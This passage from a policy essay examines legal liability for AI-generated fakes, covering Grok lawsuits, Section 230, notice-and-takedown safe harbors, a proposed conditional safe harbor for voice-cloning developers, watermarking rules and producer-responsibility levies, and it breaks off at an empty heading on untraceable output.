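The order on images of real people rests on data-protection law, which may also limit the hosting exemption. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's highest court held that a website's operator shared responsibility for the sensitive personal data in an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, and could not use the hosting exemptions to avoid it. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, observes that Grok's case goes further because Grok creates the images, while Russmedia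 only hosted someone else's advertisement.

*Russmedia* concerned a deliberate lie about an identified woman, so it is more relevant to the head teacher's case than any of the chatbot rulings. The clip of her also uses a real person's image, although a false accusation of violence at work may not involve the kind of sensitive data at issue in *Russmedia*. Data-protection law would not help voters who received a false election date, and its allowances for journalism and art might protect a parody of a politician.

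No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers Grok's images. A suit by three Tennessee teenagers could test the question (Miller, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026)). That suit and the proposed class action over similar images are both in federal court in California. A judge in New York has sent a similar suit, apparently Ashley St. Clair's, to Texas, where a different federal appeals court would hear any appeal (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

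Virginia's and Oregon's suits try to avoid the problem by focusing on what the companies told the public about their safeguards. The companies made those assurances themselves, regardless of who made the images. Google's app-store case shows that this approach does not always work, but other people had made those apps, whereas Grok generated the images. According to Popular AI, X's safety team replied that users had deliberately evaded the safeguards. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each willful violation, so the total would depend heavily on what the court counts as one violation.

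Minnesota regulated the tool directly, with a law that took effect in August 2026. It bars websites and software developers from letting users create realistic nude images of identifiable people from photographs that did not show them naked. xAI argues that the law restricts free speech. A trial judge refused to suspend it, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit put it on hold while the case continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). xAI has meanwhile begun suing users who it alleges evaded its safeguards, which would shift the cost to them if they can pay.

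### A defense to liability or an immunity from suit

Section 230 is most valuable to a company when it ends a suit before the expensive stages. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit weakened that benefit in *California v. Meta*, one of more than 3,000 suits against social media companies, by holding that Section 230 is a defense to liability and not an immunity from suit. A trial judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start, but if the judge refuses, the company generally has to wait until the case ends to appeal.

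Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the whole point of Section 230 was early dismissal, because websites that fear the cost of a lawsuit will remove lawful posts to avoid one. He quotes the Ninth Circuit's own warning in *Roommates.com* about "death by ten thousand duck-bites." Cope (2026) makes a similar objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

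The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other developers have their headquarters. A developer sued in federal court there could have a sound Section 230 argument and still spend years in litigation if the trial judge rejected it, much as DuPont spent years winning its implant cases. A small voice company in that position might settle or stop offering political voices. The ruling also helps victims with strong claims. A plaintiff such as the head teacher usually needs the developer's internal records to prove that the design was defective, and she may not get them until her suit survives the motion to dismiss.

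## Conditional safe harbors and how firms responded

Unlike Section 230, a conditional safe harbor shields a firm from damages only as long as it carries out stated duties. Neglecting those duties only exposes the firm to lawsuits, so it has little reason to carry them out unless it expects those lawsuits to cost a lot.

Legislators have used conditional safe harbors, or something close to them, against pirated films, hate speech, sex trafficking and intimate images. Any assessment of the results should measure separately how much unlawful material disappeared and how much lawful material disappeared with it.

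### Copyright notices

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, protects a site that hosts users' uploads if it names an agent to receive complaints, promptly removes the files that copyright owners identify, and has a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. The site does not have to search for pirated files. A user who thinks a removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, and the site restores the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a file as infringing can owe damages.

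A site that receives a doubtful copyright notice has little reason to examine it. If a court finds the site liable, the minimum award is usually $750 per work, so ignoring a notice with a one-in-ten chance of being valid has an expected cost of at least $75 before lawyers' fees. The clip may earn a few cents in advertising. Section 512 also protects the site from claims by the uploader if it removes a lawful file in good faith.

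*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reviewed a random sample of more than 1,800 copyright removal requests from about 108 million in a public archive, most of them sent to Google's search engine over six months. About 4% named material that plainly did not match the work in question. Nearly a third were questionable, including about 7% where the copying might have been lawful fair use. In a second sample, of requests to Google's image search, 70% were questionable, but the share fell to little more than a third after excluding one person who had sent a large part of them. Some services told the researchers that they removed files when in doubt, and users rarely sent counter-notices. The researchers assessed the requests without court rulings on the files, so the questionable shares are upper limits on the error rate.

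Copyright notices do get content removed. Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, generated nude pictures of invented people and posted 50 of them on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's rule against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the pictures reported for copyright within about a day, and none of the others within three weeks. The test was small and covered one site, but both groups contained the same kind of pictures, and the threat of damages is the most likely explanation for the difference.

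The internet provider Cox cut off only a few dozen customers for piracy. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Cox had lost the safe harbor because it routinely reconnected the customers it had cut off, which left it "essentially with no policy." The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in Cox's favor then made that loss nearly harmless. A provider that would not be liable for its customers' piracy anyway has little reason to meet the safe harbor's conditions.

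### Germany's network enforcement law

Germany's 2017 law, NetzDG, relied on fines. From January 2018, social networks with more than 2 million registered users in Germany had to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within seven days. The law covered posts that amounted to certain existing crimes, including incitement to hatred and defamation, so the head teacher could have used the procedure against the clip of her. A network that systematically failed to comply risked a fine of up to €50 million. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the law.

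Two studies found that hateful content declined. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared tweets by followers of far-right parties in Germany and Austria, which share a language, though the law applied only in Germany. In German tweets about migration and religion, the intensity of hate speech, as scored by software, fell by about two percentage points relative to Austrian tweets. The comparison cannot distinguish posts that Twitter removed from posts that users worded more carefully.

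*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) also found that posts became less hateful. It then looked for offline effects by comparing German towns where the far right had many social media followers with towns where it had few. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% after the law for each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely towns differ) of far-right social media use. Attitudes toward refugees did not change, which suggests that the law made it harder for attackers to organize. The effect is small, but most research on removal duties does not measure harm outside the platform.

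Neither study measures how many lawful posts the networks removed. The networks' own reports suggest that they did not remove everything users reported. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the roughly 215,000 items reported to it, and Twitter removed about 11% of roughly 265,000. One reason may be that the fine applied to systemic failures rather than single wrong decisions, so a network could reject a doubtful complaint without risking $750.

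For a 2024 report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, legal reviewers examined comments that had disappeared from large German Facebook pages and YouTube channels, and judged about 99% of them lawful. This is weak evidence of NetzDG's effect, because platforms also delete spam and enforce their own rules, page owners delete comments too, and the share was above 87% even in Sweden, which had no comparable law.

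### What closed after FOSTA

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which took effect in April 2018, removed part of Section 230's protection and listed no precautions a site could take to keep it. The law opened websites to some civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

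Firms began withdrawing services before the president had signed FOSTA, the 2018 US sex-trafficking law. Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its personal ads, including those for ordinary dating, explaining that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not put its other services at risk. Reddit closed several forums. Like the polymer suppliers, Craigslist gave up a service that earned it little because that service could have exposed the whole company to a lawsuit.

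*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked for FOSTA's benefits. By March 2021 prosecutors had used the new crime once, partly because older laws against racketeering and money laundering already worked, and no victim had won damages under the law's civil provisions. The online commercial sex market had scattered across many sites, some of them abroad, and the FBI found it harder to identify victims and traffickers. FOSTA did not cause all of this, because the FBI had used older laws to seize Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads, five days before FOSTA took effect. The loss of personal ads is easier to attribute to FOSTA, because Craigslist named the bill as its reason for removing them.

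A statute that made voice companies liable for political fakes without specifying what a careful company should do would invite the same response.

### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without the subject's consent. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces these duties with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but the Act creates no claim for damages against platforms.

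The Take It Down Act gives platforms a stronger incentive to remove content than copyright law does. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a platform that takes down a lawful picture in good faith is protected from a suit by its creator. The Act also has no counter-notice and no penalty for a false request. Jess Miers calls it "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025). The crime does not cover images of adults that are a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that speech on matters of public concern generally has greater constitutional protection.

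Enforcement so far has consisted mostly of warnings. The FTC opened a complaints website on the first day, and Chairman Andrew Ferguson had already reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. According to its announcement, the agency then wrote to 12 "nudify" sites, whose tools undress people in photographs, because they seemed to have no way for victims to request removal. It told them the letters were not a formal finding of violation. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which the agency published in September, gives instructions for victims whose requests have gone unanswered. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act by early December.

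Prosecutors have gone further against users. In the first sentencing under the Take It Down Act, a court gave James Strahler 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats to many victims, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the law, reports the first seizures of web domains.

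Nobody outside the platforms yet knows how many requests they receive or how many concern lawful pictures. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges companies to add those figures to their regular transparency reports. A German-style reporting duty would have required at least that.

The letters to the nudify sites also show that a removal duty suits a generator poorly. A site can have a perfect form for removal requests and still generate another picture a minute later, and most of the harm comes after users have copied the pictures elsewhere, such as to a school group chat.

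### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would extend notice and removal to realistic fakes of anyone's voice or face. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). A few senators had First Amendment concerns that they hoped to settle before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor, brought the bill to the Senate floor on September 30. Ted Cruz, who had introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill appears to have had no later vote by early December.

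The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives each person a right to authorize digital replicas of themselves. A platform escapes liability if it removes an unauthorized replica as soon as is feasible after a notice, and the main sites for user uploads must also remove later uploads of the same file. A platform that tried in good faith to comply but failed owes $25,000 per work, or the victim's actual losses plus its own profits if that is more. One that made no such effort owes $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work, which it would reach at 150 displays. The head teacher could therefore collect a substantial sum from a careless platform without proving her losses.

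The bill would count as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not block her claim. It would not override state laws on election fakes or state-law claims that already existed on January 2, 2025, which should include those under Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

The NO FAKES Act exempts satire and parody, and anyone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether an exemption applies owes at least $25,000. This is a better defense against careless notices than copyright law offers. The counter-notice, which Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes as the bill's most significant change, is harder to use. The person who posted the material must sign before a notary in person and give an address, which the platform passes to the complainant. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the material. If a campaign sent a notice about Kohls's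 Harris video 13 days before an election and the platform removed the video, a counter-notice could not restore it before the vote.

Under the bill, by contrast, a developer owes nothing for fakes that users publish unless it built or marketed its product to make unauthorized replicas of particular people, or the product has little other commercial use. A website that sold "your boss's voice" would be liable. ElevenLabs would probably be protected, whether it compared a live reading with the uploaded sample or relied on a tick box. Because this safe harbor imposes no duties, it gives a general-purpose voice service no reason to take care.

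### A bargain for developers

A legislature could exempt the developer of a hosted model from damages for its users' deliberate falsehoods if the developer fulfilled four duties.

To qualify for the safe harbor, a provider would mark its output so that software could recognize it and trace it to the service. It would check customers, which for a voice service means verifying payment details and requiring a live reading from the person whose voice the customer wants to copy. It would investigate reports, suspend the account if a report was sound, and preserve the evidence. It would also keep records linking each output to an account for a fixed period and disclose them only under a court order.

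The older laws suggest some details for a developer safe harbor. A developer cannot remove a clip from a parents' group, because it does not host the clip, but it can act on a complaint to prevent the next one. A complaint could also lead a developer to close a satirist's account, so complainants should face a penalty for reckless reports, and the customer needs a quick way to reply. The statute should also state that a developer does not lose protection because it looked for abuse and missed some. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, report the criticism that an earlier EU directive, which lacked such a clause, gave platforms a reason not to look.

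The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would set easier conditions for immunity, but it addresses AI errors in professional work rather than disinformation. A developer would be immune from civil suits over its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behavior, tell professionals about known limitations, and update these documents within 30 days of finding a new kind of failure. A developer that acted recklessly or fraudulently would lose the immunity.

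Disclosure makes sense when the user is a doctor, who can read the documents and decide when to distrust the product. Doctors also usually have insurance, and Hay and Spier found that liability on the buyer alone works well when the buyer is solvent. Someone who wants to fake a head teacher's voice has no use for a list of the model's limitations, except to learn which safeguards are weak. If the developer gained immunity by disclosing those documents, the victim could sue only the user, who couldn't pay.

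### One developer that complies and one that does not

The voice service with 200,000 clones a year and $800,000 of expected harm illustrates both cases. The consent check costs $200,000 and prevents $320,000 of the harm. Suppose the mark, the complaints desk and the records together cost another $60,000 and prevent $40,000 more, mostly by stopping repeat offenders. Suppose also that a developer outside the safe harbor has residual liability, and that the users who cause harm cannot pay any damages.

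| | Complies | Does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the four duties | $260,000 | $0 |
| Harm its users do | $440,000 | $800,000 |
| Damages if every victim wins | $0 | $800,000 |
| Damages if victims recover a quarter of the harm | $0 | $200,000 |

If every victim sues and wins, complying saves the developer $540,000. If victims recover only a quarter of the harm, the developer saves $60,000 by not complying. The break-even point is a recovery of about a third. If ordinary negligence applied outside the harbor, a developer that didn't comply would owe at most the $360,000 in harm that the duties would have prevented, and complying would save money only if victims recovered more than 72% of that amount.

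Fixed damages awards can make liability more expensive for a firm than meeting the safe harbor's conditions. This service harms about 100 people each year, and at $25,000 each, eleven successful claims would cost more than the four duties. A legislature that wants firms to comply therefore has to set the award as carefully as the conditions.

A victim's remedies also depend on whether the service complied with the safe harbor. If it did, a woman impersonated through it gets the account responsible suspended and, with a court order, the impersonator's name, but no money from the developer. If the service was careless, she could recover all her losses.

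A victim who wants to sue has to know which service made the recording. Developers that comply mark their output so it can be traced to them, but careless developers don't, so the ones that deserve to pay are harder to find. Victims who identify the impersonator may be able to trace the service through his payments. In other cases, a regulator would have to test services by trying to clone strangers' voices and checking the results for a mark, and penalize services that claim protection without meeting the conditions.

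### Paper compliance and small firms

Critics object that firms will do the minimum needed to meet the letter of any condition, and they have evidence. Cox had a written policy against repeat infringers but reconnected them anyway. Under the German law, Facebook reported only 1,704 complaints in the period when Twitter reported 265,000, largely because Facebook's complaint form was hard to find. Germany fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. The four voice services that Consumer Reports found relying on a tick box would already comply with a statute that required them to "obtain confirmation of consent."

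Conditions that measure results are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. A statute could require that the consent check let through no more than five of 100 recordings of strangers submitted by an outside tester, and let a regulator lower that number as checks improve. A similar test would work for the mark. This kind of test can't establish how well a filter on scripts works, so a conditional safe harbor should probably not require a filter, even though a script like Kramer's would then pass if read in a voice the customer is allowed to use.

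The other common objection is that duties favor large firms, which can spread the cost. The service in the example would pay $60,000 for a mark, a complaints desk and records, or $0.30 per clone. At the same total cost, a competitor that makes 10,000 clones a year would pay $6 per clone. Google says YouTube has spent more than $100 million on Content ID, its system for matching uploads to copyrighted works, and a new video site could hardly spend that much.

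Lefouili and Madio raise the same concern about uniform rules for platforms and discuss extra duties for very large ones, similar to the German law, which applied only to platforms with more than 2 million users. A size threshold suits voice cloning less well than social networks, where a small audience limits the harm. One recording from a tiny cloning service can empty a company's bank account, and an exempt service would attract customers that others had turned away. A better compromise would exempt small firms from the reporting and paperwork but still require the consent check, because most of the check's cost rises with the number of clones, so small firms would pay less.

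A safe harbor may not protect a small firm, even one that complies fully, if proving compliance takes years. A federal court ruled in 2009 that the video site Veoh had met the conditions of the copyright safe harbor. Veoh filed for bankruptcy a few months later, and its founder partly blamed the lawsuit. The law that protected suppliers of implant materials let them get out of a suit early. A safe harbor for AI developers would need to do the same, perhaps through a regulator's certificate that a court accepts unless the plaintiff has evidence of a lapse.

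A group that releases open weights could meet only the marking condition, however much it spent, so a statute written for hosted services would leave it with full residual liability for every fake. To avoid that, a legislature would have to set conditions the group can meet before release, such as building in a mark and testing how easily others can remove the safeguards, and accept that these conditions would prevent less harm.

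## Extended producer responsibility applied to AI output

Negligence, strict liability and conditional safe harbors all rely on the threat of a lawsuit. That threat is weak when nobody can show a loss of their own, as with the 5,000 foreign articles, or when nobody can tell which model made a fake. Extended producer responsibility (EPR), the arrangement that funds battery recycling, avoids both problems because it charges producers without a lawsuit.

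### From Swedish waste policy to AI

The Swedish researcher Thomas Lindhqvist introduced extended producer responsibility in a 1990 report for the country's environment ministry. At the time, towns usually paid to dispose of worn-out products, so manufacturers had little reason to consider that cost when designing them. If manufacturers had to pay, a product's price would include the cost of disposal, and designs that were easier to recycle would save them money. Lindhqvist's *Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (2000) treats better design as the policy's main purpose and funding for recycling as a further advantage.

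Thomas Lindhqvist distinguished five kinds of producer responsibility, and each has a rough counterpart for AI. Liability means paying for proven damage. Economic responsibility means paying for collection and recycling, which for AI would be a levy to cover the cost of fakes. Physical responsibility means handling the waste. A developer can't collect a fake that people have already forwarded, but it can mark its output and give others a tool for recognizing it. Informative responsibility means telling people about the product, for example how often a consent check fails. Ownership means the producer keeps the product throughout its life, much as a developer keeps control of a model by running it on its own servers.

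The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) advises governments on extended producer responsibility (EPR). Its *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2016) defines EPR as extending a producer's responsibility for a product to the stage after consumers have finished with it. The report counts about 400 schemes worldwide, more than a third of them for electronics. No country appears to run one for AI output, so an AI version has to be designed by analogy with waste schemes and levies on other industries.

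### Paying or doing, alone or together

Under extended producer responsibility (EPR), producers either pay for the collection of their used products or organize it themselves. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2024) calls these financial and operational EPR. Under financial EPR, for example, a town collects used bottles and bills the producers. Under operational EPR, producers usually have to meet a target, such as recycling a set share of what they sell.

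Producers can comply individually or together. Sharing trucks and sorting plants is much cheaper, so most join a producer responsibility organization, which collects fees from its members and arranges the work. The organization can charge a flat fee, which is the same for every member per item or per tonne, or a modulated fee, which varies with design. A modulated fee is lower for a bottle that recyclers can easily process than for one they can't.

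Pooling weakens the incentive to improve a design. If a television manufacturer pays to make its sets easier to take apart, the whole group's costs fall, and under a flat fee its competitors share the saving. Atasu and Subramanian modeled this in *Extended Producer Responsibility for E-Waste* (2012) and found that individual responsibility gives better design incentives, while pooling lets firms free-ride on their competitors' efforts. Varying the fee is a compromise. It can strengthen the incentive but makes the system more complex, according to the OECD working paper *Modulated fees for Extended Producer Responsibility schemes (EPR)*.

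Governments also choose whether to make a scheme compulsory. The OECD's 2024 paper concludes that voluntary business schemes have not provided lasting funding. South Africa, for example, made its scheme mandatory in 2021 after voluntary efforts raised too little money.

### Recycling rose, but designs changed little

France has more experience with EPR than most countries. Paugam, Outters-Perehinec and colleagues (2024) reviewed its schemes in *Performances et gouvernance des filières à responsabilité élargie du producteur*, a report for three government inspectorates. Between 2010 and 2022, the waste the schemes collected grew by 2.9 million tonnes, while the waste they covered grew by only 0.7 million. The share recycled rose from 39% to 50%. But 40% of the waste was still not collected, and two thirds of the schemes with available data missed their collection targets.

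These totals can't show what would have happened without EPR. In its 2016 review, the OECD warns that data are poor and that other policies changed at the same time, though it thinks EPR probably helped raise recycling rates in many countries.

The evidence on design is more discouraging. In 25 European countries between 1998 and 2015, fees paid by packaging producers led to a very small reduction in packaging and no systematic switch between materials. The OECD also found in 2016 that extended producer responsibility was seldom enough to change product design.

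France tried to fix this by varying the fees producers pay. It began in 2010, and 15 schemes had varied fees by 2025, according to *Everything you need to know about EPR fee modulation*, a guide from ADEME, the French environment agency. In *Eco-modulation as a driver for eco-design*, Micheaux and Aggeri found that varied fees for electronics had little direct effect on products but had indirect effects on innovation and on cooperation within the industry. In October 2025 the French Senate's finance committee concluded in *Recyclage, réutilisation et réparation* that the varied fees had missed their goals.

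One likely reason is that the industry helps to set them. *Lessons from France* (Heffernan, 2023) reports that the consultant Flore Berlingen calculated that 95% of the adjustments were bonuses and 5% were penalties. Berlingen suspects that organizations run by producers avoid penalizing producers. The inspectors saw the same conflict of interest, and added that the government almost never punished organizations that missed their targets or companies that dodged the fees. The Senate committee noted that when a sector has only one organization, the government can't credibly threaten to withdraw its license, because that would suspend the whole scheme.

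Another reason may be that the adjustments are small. Since 2021, French penalties have been allowed to exceed the original fee. But the January 2026 list from Ecosystem, an organization that handles electronic waste, includes an adjustment of €16.67 for a laptop, a small fraction of what most laptops cost.

The packaging industry has published a more favorable result. EUROPEN's *EPR system performance in the European Union* (2026) finds that countries with finely varied fees recycle 16.5 percentage points more of their packaging than countries with flat or basic fees. But the countries with finely varied fees may also have better sorting plants or stricter landfill rules, and a higher recycling rate doesn't show that producers redesigned their packaging.

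### Levies for vaccine injuries and gambling

The United States has used a levy to compensate individuals since 1988. Earlier that decade, parents sued over injuries they blamed on the whooping-cough vaccine. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Congress responded by creating an injury compensation program in 1986 and a vaccine tax to fund it in 1987. Since 1997 the tax has been 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25.

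An injured person applies to the US vaccine injury fund before suing the manufacturer and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. If a case fits the table, the court presumes the vaccine caused the injury unless the government shows another cause. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion and accumulated more than $4 billion, while many claimants wait years for a decision, partly because Congress limited the number of officials who hear the cases to eight. French recycling organizations similarly held reserves equal to about half a year's fees at the end of 2022, although many had missed their targets.

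The vaccine tax is the same for a careful manufacturer and a careless one, so it does nothing to improve design. *Bruesewitz* held that the 1986 law also bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. Congress could accept this because the Food and Drug Administration must approve a vaccine before anyone sells it. Voice models need no such approval, so a flat tax combined with immunity from suit would give their developers little financial reason to take care.

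Britain's gambling levy, which started in April 2025, pays for treatment, prevention and research but compensates nobody directly. Gambling companies previously had to contribute to such work but could choose the amount, and some gave as little as £1. Online casinos and bookmakers now pay 1.1% of what they win from customers, most betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%, and lower-risk businesses such as bingo halls pay less. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year.

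The levy's rate depends on the type of gambling, not on the company's record. If an online casino persuades its heaviest losers to stop, it pays less only because it has won less from them. The levy is also too new for anyone to know whether it has changed how companies behave. For AI, the attraction of such a levy is that it is simple to administer, because a tax office can check a company's revenue much more easily than the harm its customers have done.

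### Marking output and detecting it

The European Union already makes developers partly responsible for their systems' output. Article 50 of its AI Act, in force since August 2, 2026, requires whoever puts a generative system on the market to mark its audio, images, video and text so that software can recognize them as artificial. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave developers of systems already on the market before August until December 2 to start marking, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Material in circulation before August 2 can stay unmarked, as the law firm COBALT notes. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*).

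A voluntary code gives the details, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply. The European Commission announced the final version in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code combines several marks, including digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Signatories also have to supply detection tools, in most cases free of charge. The code doesn't require them to detect content after someone has stripped out the marks, on the grounds that the technology is too immature (Slaughter and May, *Transparency of AI-generated content*).

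California's AI Transparency Act covers fewer companies and less material. It applies to developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. They must offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden mark that gives the company's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Developers can be fined $5,000 a day for each violation. Legislators moved the start date to August 2, 2026, to match the EU's. From January 2027, large platforms must also look for such marks and show users what they find, and websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't add the marks.

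A text watermark, such as the one Google uses for its Gemini chatbot, hides a signal in the choice of words, because text has no pixels or sound waves to alter. In a simpler, widely studied method, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before the model picks each word, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick from the favored half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favored words. A 200-word passage of ordinary writing would contain about 100 of them. A passage with 130 is almost certainly watermarked, since chance would produce that many less than once in 50,000 passages.

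The method is weak on short texts. A 12-word headline would contain eight or more favored words by chance about one time in five. Rewording a text also removes the signal. The watermark could therefore help an editor who receives a long article from a fictitious reporter, if the text has not been reworded and the editor has access to the detector. It could not have helped the New Hampshire voters, who heard a script that Kramer wrote himself. An audio watermark might have identified that recording, but only if someone had checked for it, and California requires platforms, not telephone carriers, to check.

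Marking makes the developer do something useful before any harm occurs, and it costs a hosted service little. But like a recycling logo on a bottle, it doesn't pay for the damage. The EU's minimum requirement is only that software can tell the content is artificial, so a levy that varied with each company's share of the harm would need marks that name the company, as California's do.

### What a levy on developers could pay for

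The levy would fund detection, corrections and payments to victims. Detection money could pay for tools and staff at newspapers, schools and election offices, which can't each employ a specialist. Correction money could have reimbursed the League of Women Voters for its work on the robocalls. Both would help address the harm from the foreign articles, for which most readers have no legal claim.

The fund could pay victims using a table like the one for vaccine injuries. The table might list a fabricated video of a real person, followed within 30 days by the loss of a job. The head teacher would show that the clip was synthetic and that the school dismissed her within the week. The fund would presume that the clip caused her dismissal unless it found another reason, and would pay her a fixed sum or her lost salary up to a limit. She would not have to find the man who made the clip, identify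 the model or prove that its developer was careless. If the man had money, the fund could then sue him to recover the payment, as insurers do after paying a claim.

Corrections are the most sensitive item, because an official body that chose which stories to correct would be ruling on what is true in the middle of a campaign, and its opponents would accuse it of bias. Paying only for corrections about when, where and how to vote would avoid most of these disputes, but it would not cover false stories about candidates.

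Developers may also go out of business before they can be charged a levy. Lindhqvist faced the same problem with cars, which may become waste 15 years after the sale, when the manufacturer may no longer exist and recycling costs may have changed. His solution was to collect the money in advance and refund any excess. A voice service could likewise pay a deposit when it released a new model and get part of it back if its customers did less harm than expected. Legislators would have to waive the deposit, or set it very low, for groups that give their model weights away.

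### Two developers and two ways to charge them

How a levy is divided among developers matters more than how much it raises. In a hypothetical case, two developers produce equal amounts of output, but investigators trace $10 million of harm to the first and $90 million to the second, and the levy must raise the full $100 million. A pooled fee based on volume charges each developer $50 million, while a fee based on traced harm charges the first $10 million and the second $90 million. If the second developer then finds a safeguard that halves the harm its users do to $45 million, and the levy falls to match, it saves $45 million under the traced fee but only $22.5 million under the pooled fee.

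| Yearly fee | Pooled, by volume | By traced harm |
|---|---|---|
| First developer, before | $50m | $10m |
| Second developer, before | $50m | $90m |
| First developer, after | $27.5m | $10m |
| Second developer, after | $27.5m | $45m |

The safeguard prevents $45 million of harm. Under the pooled fee, the second developer saves $22.5 million, and the first saves the same amount without doing anything. Under the fee based on traced harm, the second developer saves the full $45 million. If the safeguard costs $30 million, the second developer buys it only under the fee based on traced harm. A developer in a pool keeps a share of the saving equal to its share of the output, so in a pool of ten equal-sized developers, the second developer would save $4.5 million.

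Investigators will never trace all of the harm. If they trace a fraction t of each developer's harm and the fund divides the rest by volume, the second developer saves $22.5 million plus t times another $22.5 million. That covers the $30 million cost of the safeguard once t reaches one third, so tracing can make the safeguard worthwhile even if it misses most of the harm.

But this rule gives the second developer a cheaper way to cut its bill. If all harm was traceable at first, the developer could leave its harm at $90 million and stop marking its output. All $90 million would become untraceable, the fund would divide it equally between the two developers, and the second would pay $45 million. It would save as much as if it had halved the harm, without buying the safeguard. The first developer's bill would rise from $10 million to $55 million. To prevent this, the fund would have to test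 the marks regularly and charge untraced harm first to companies whose marks failed. In this example, the second developer would again pay the whole $90 million.

### When nobody can weigh the harm

The main objection is that harm from disinformation can't be measured as waste can. A recycling plant can weigh a tonne of glass and knows roughly what it will cost to process. Two identical cloned recordings can do very different amounts of harm, depending on who hears them and what they believe. Fraud losses can be measured from bank records, and the head teacher's loss can be estimated from salary, but no instrument measures what the Iranian articles did to anyone's trust in the news. For diffuse harm, the $100 million in the example would be a political decision about how much to spend on detection and corrections, much as British ministers decided how much the gambling levy should raise.

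A fee could also depend on the design of the service instead of the harm. French varied fees already work like this. The fee for a laptop depends on features that predict what will happen to it, such as how easily someone can repair it, so nobody has to track each laptop to the recycling plant. For a voice service, a regulator could base the fee on the same outside test of the consent check that a conditional safe harbor might use.

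The French experience suggests that the difference in fees has to be large. In the earlier example of a voice service, the check costs $1 per clone and prevents $1.60 of harm. A 20-cent discount for passing the test would reward services that already had the check but would not persuade any other service to install one. Any discount between $1 and $1.60 would pay for the check without exceeding the harm prevented. A regulator would have to set the amount itself, since French producers who had a say in their own fees created a system made up almost entirely of bonuses.

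This method can't work for every safeguard. If the fee also depended on a filter for political scripts, it would reward a service for refusing satire. The regulator might also have to let services pass the consent test even if they make an exception for labeled parody like Kohls's.

### Output that nobody can trace

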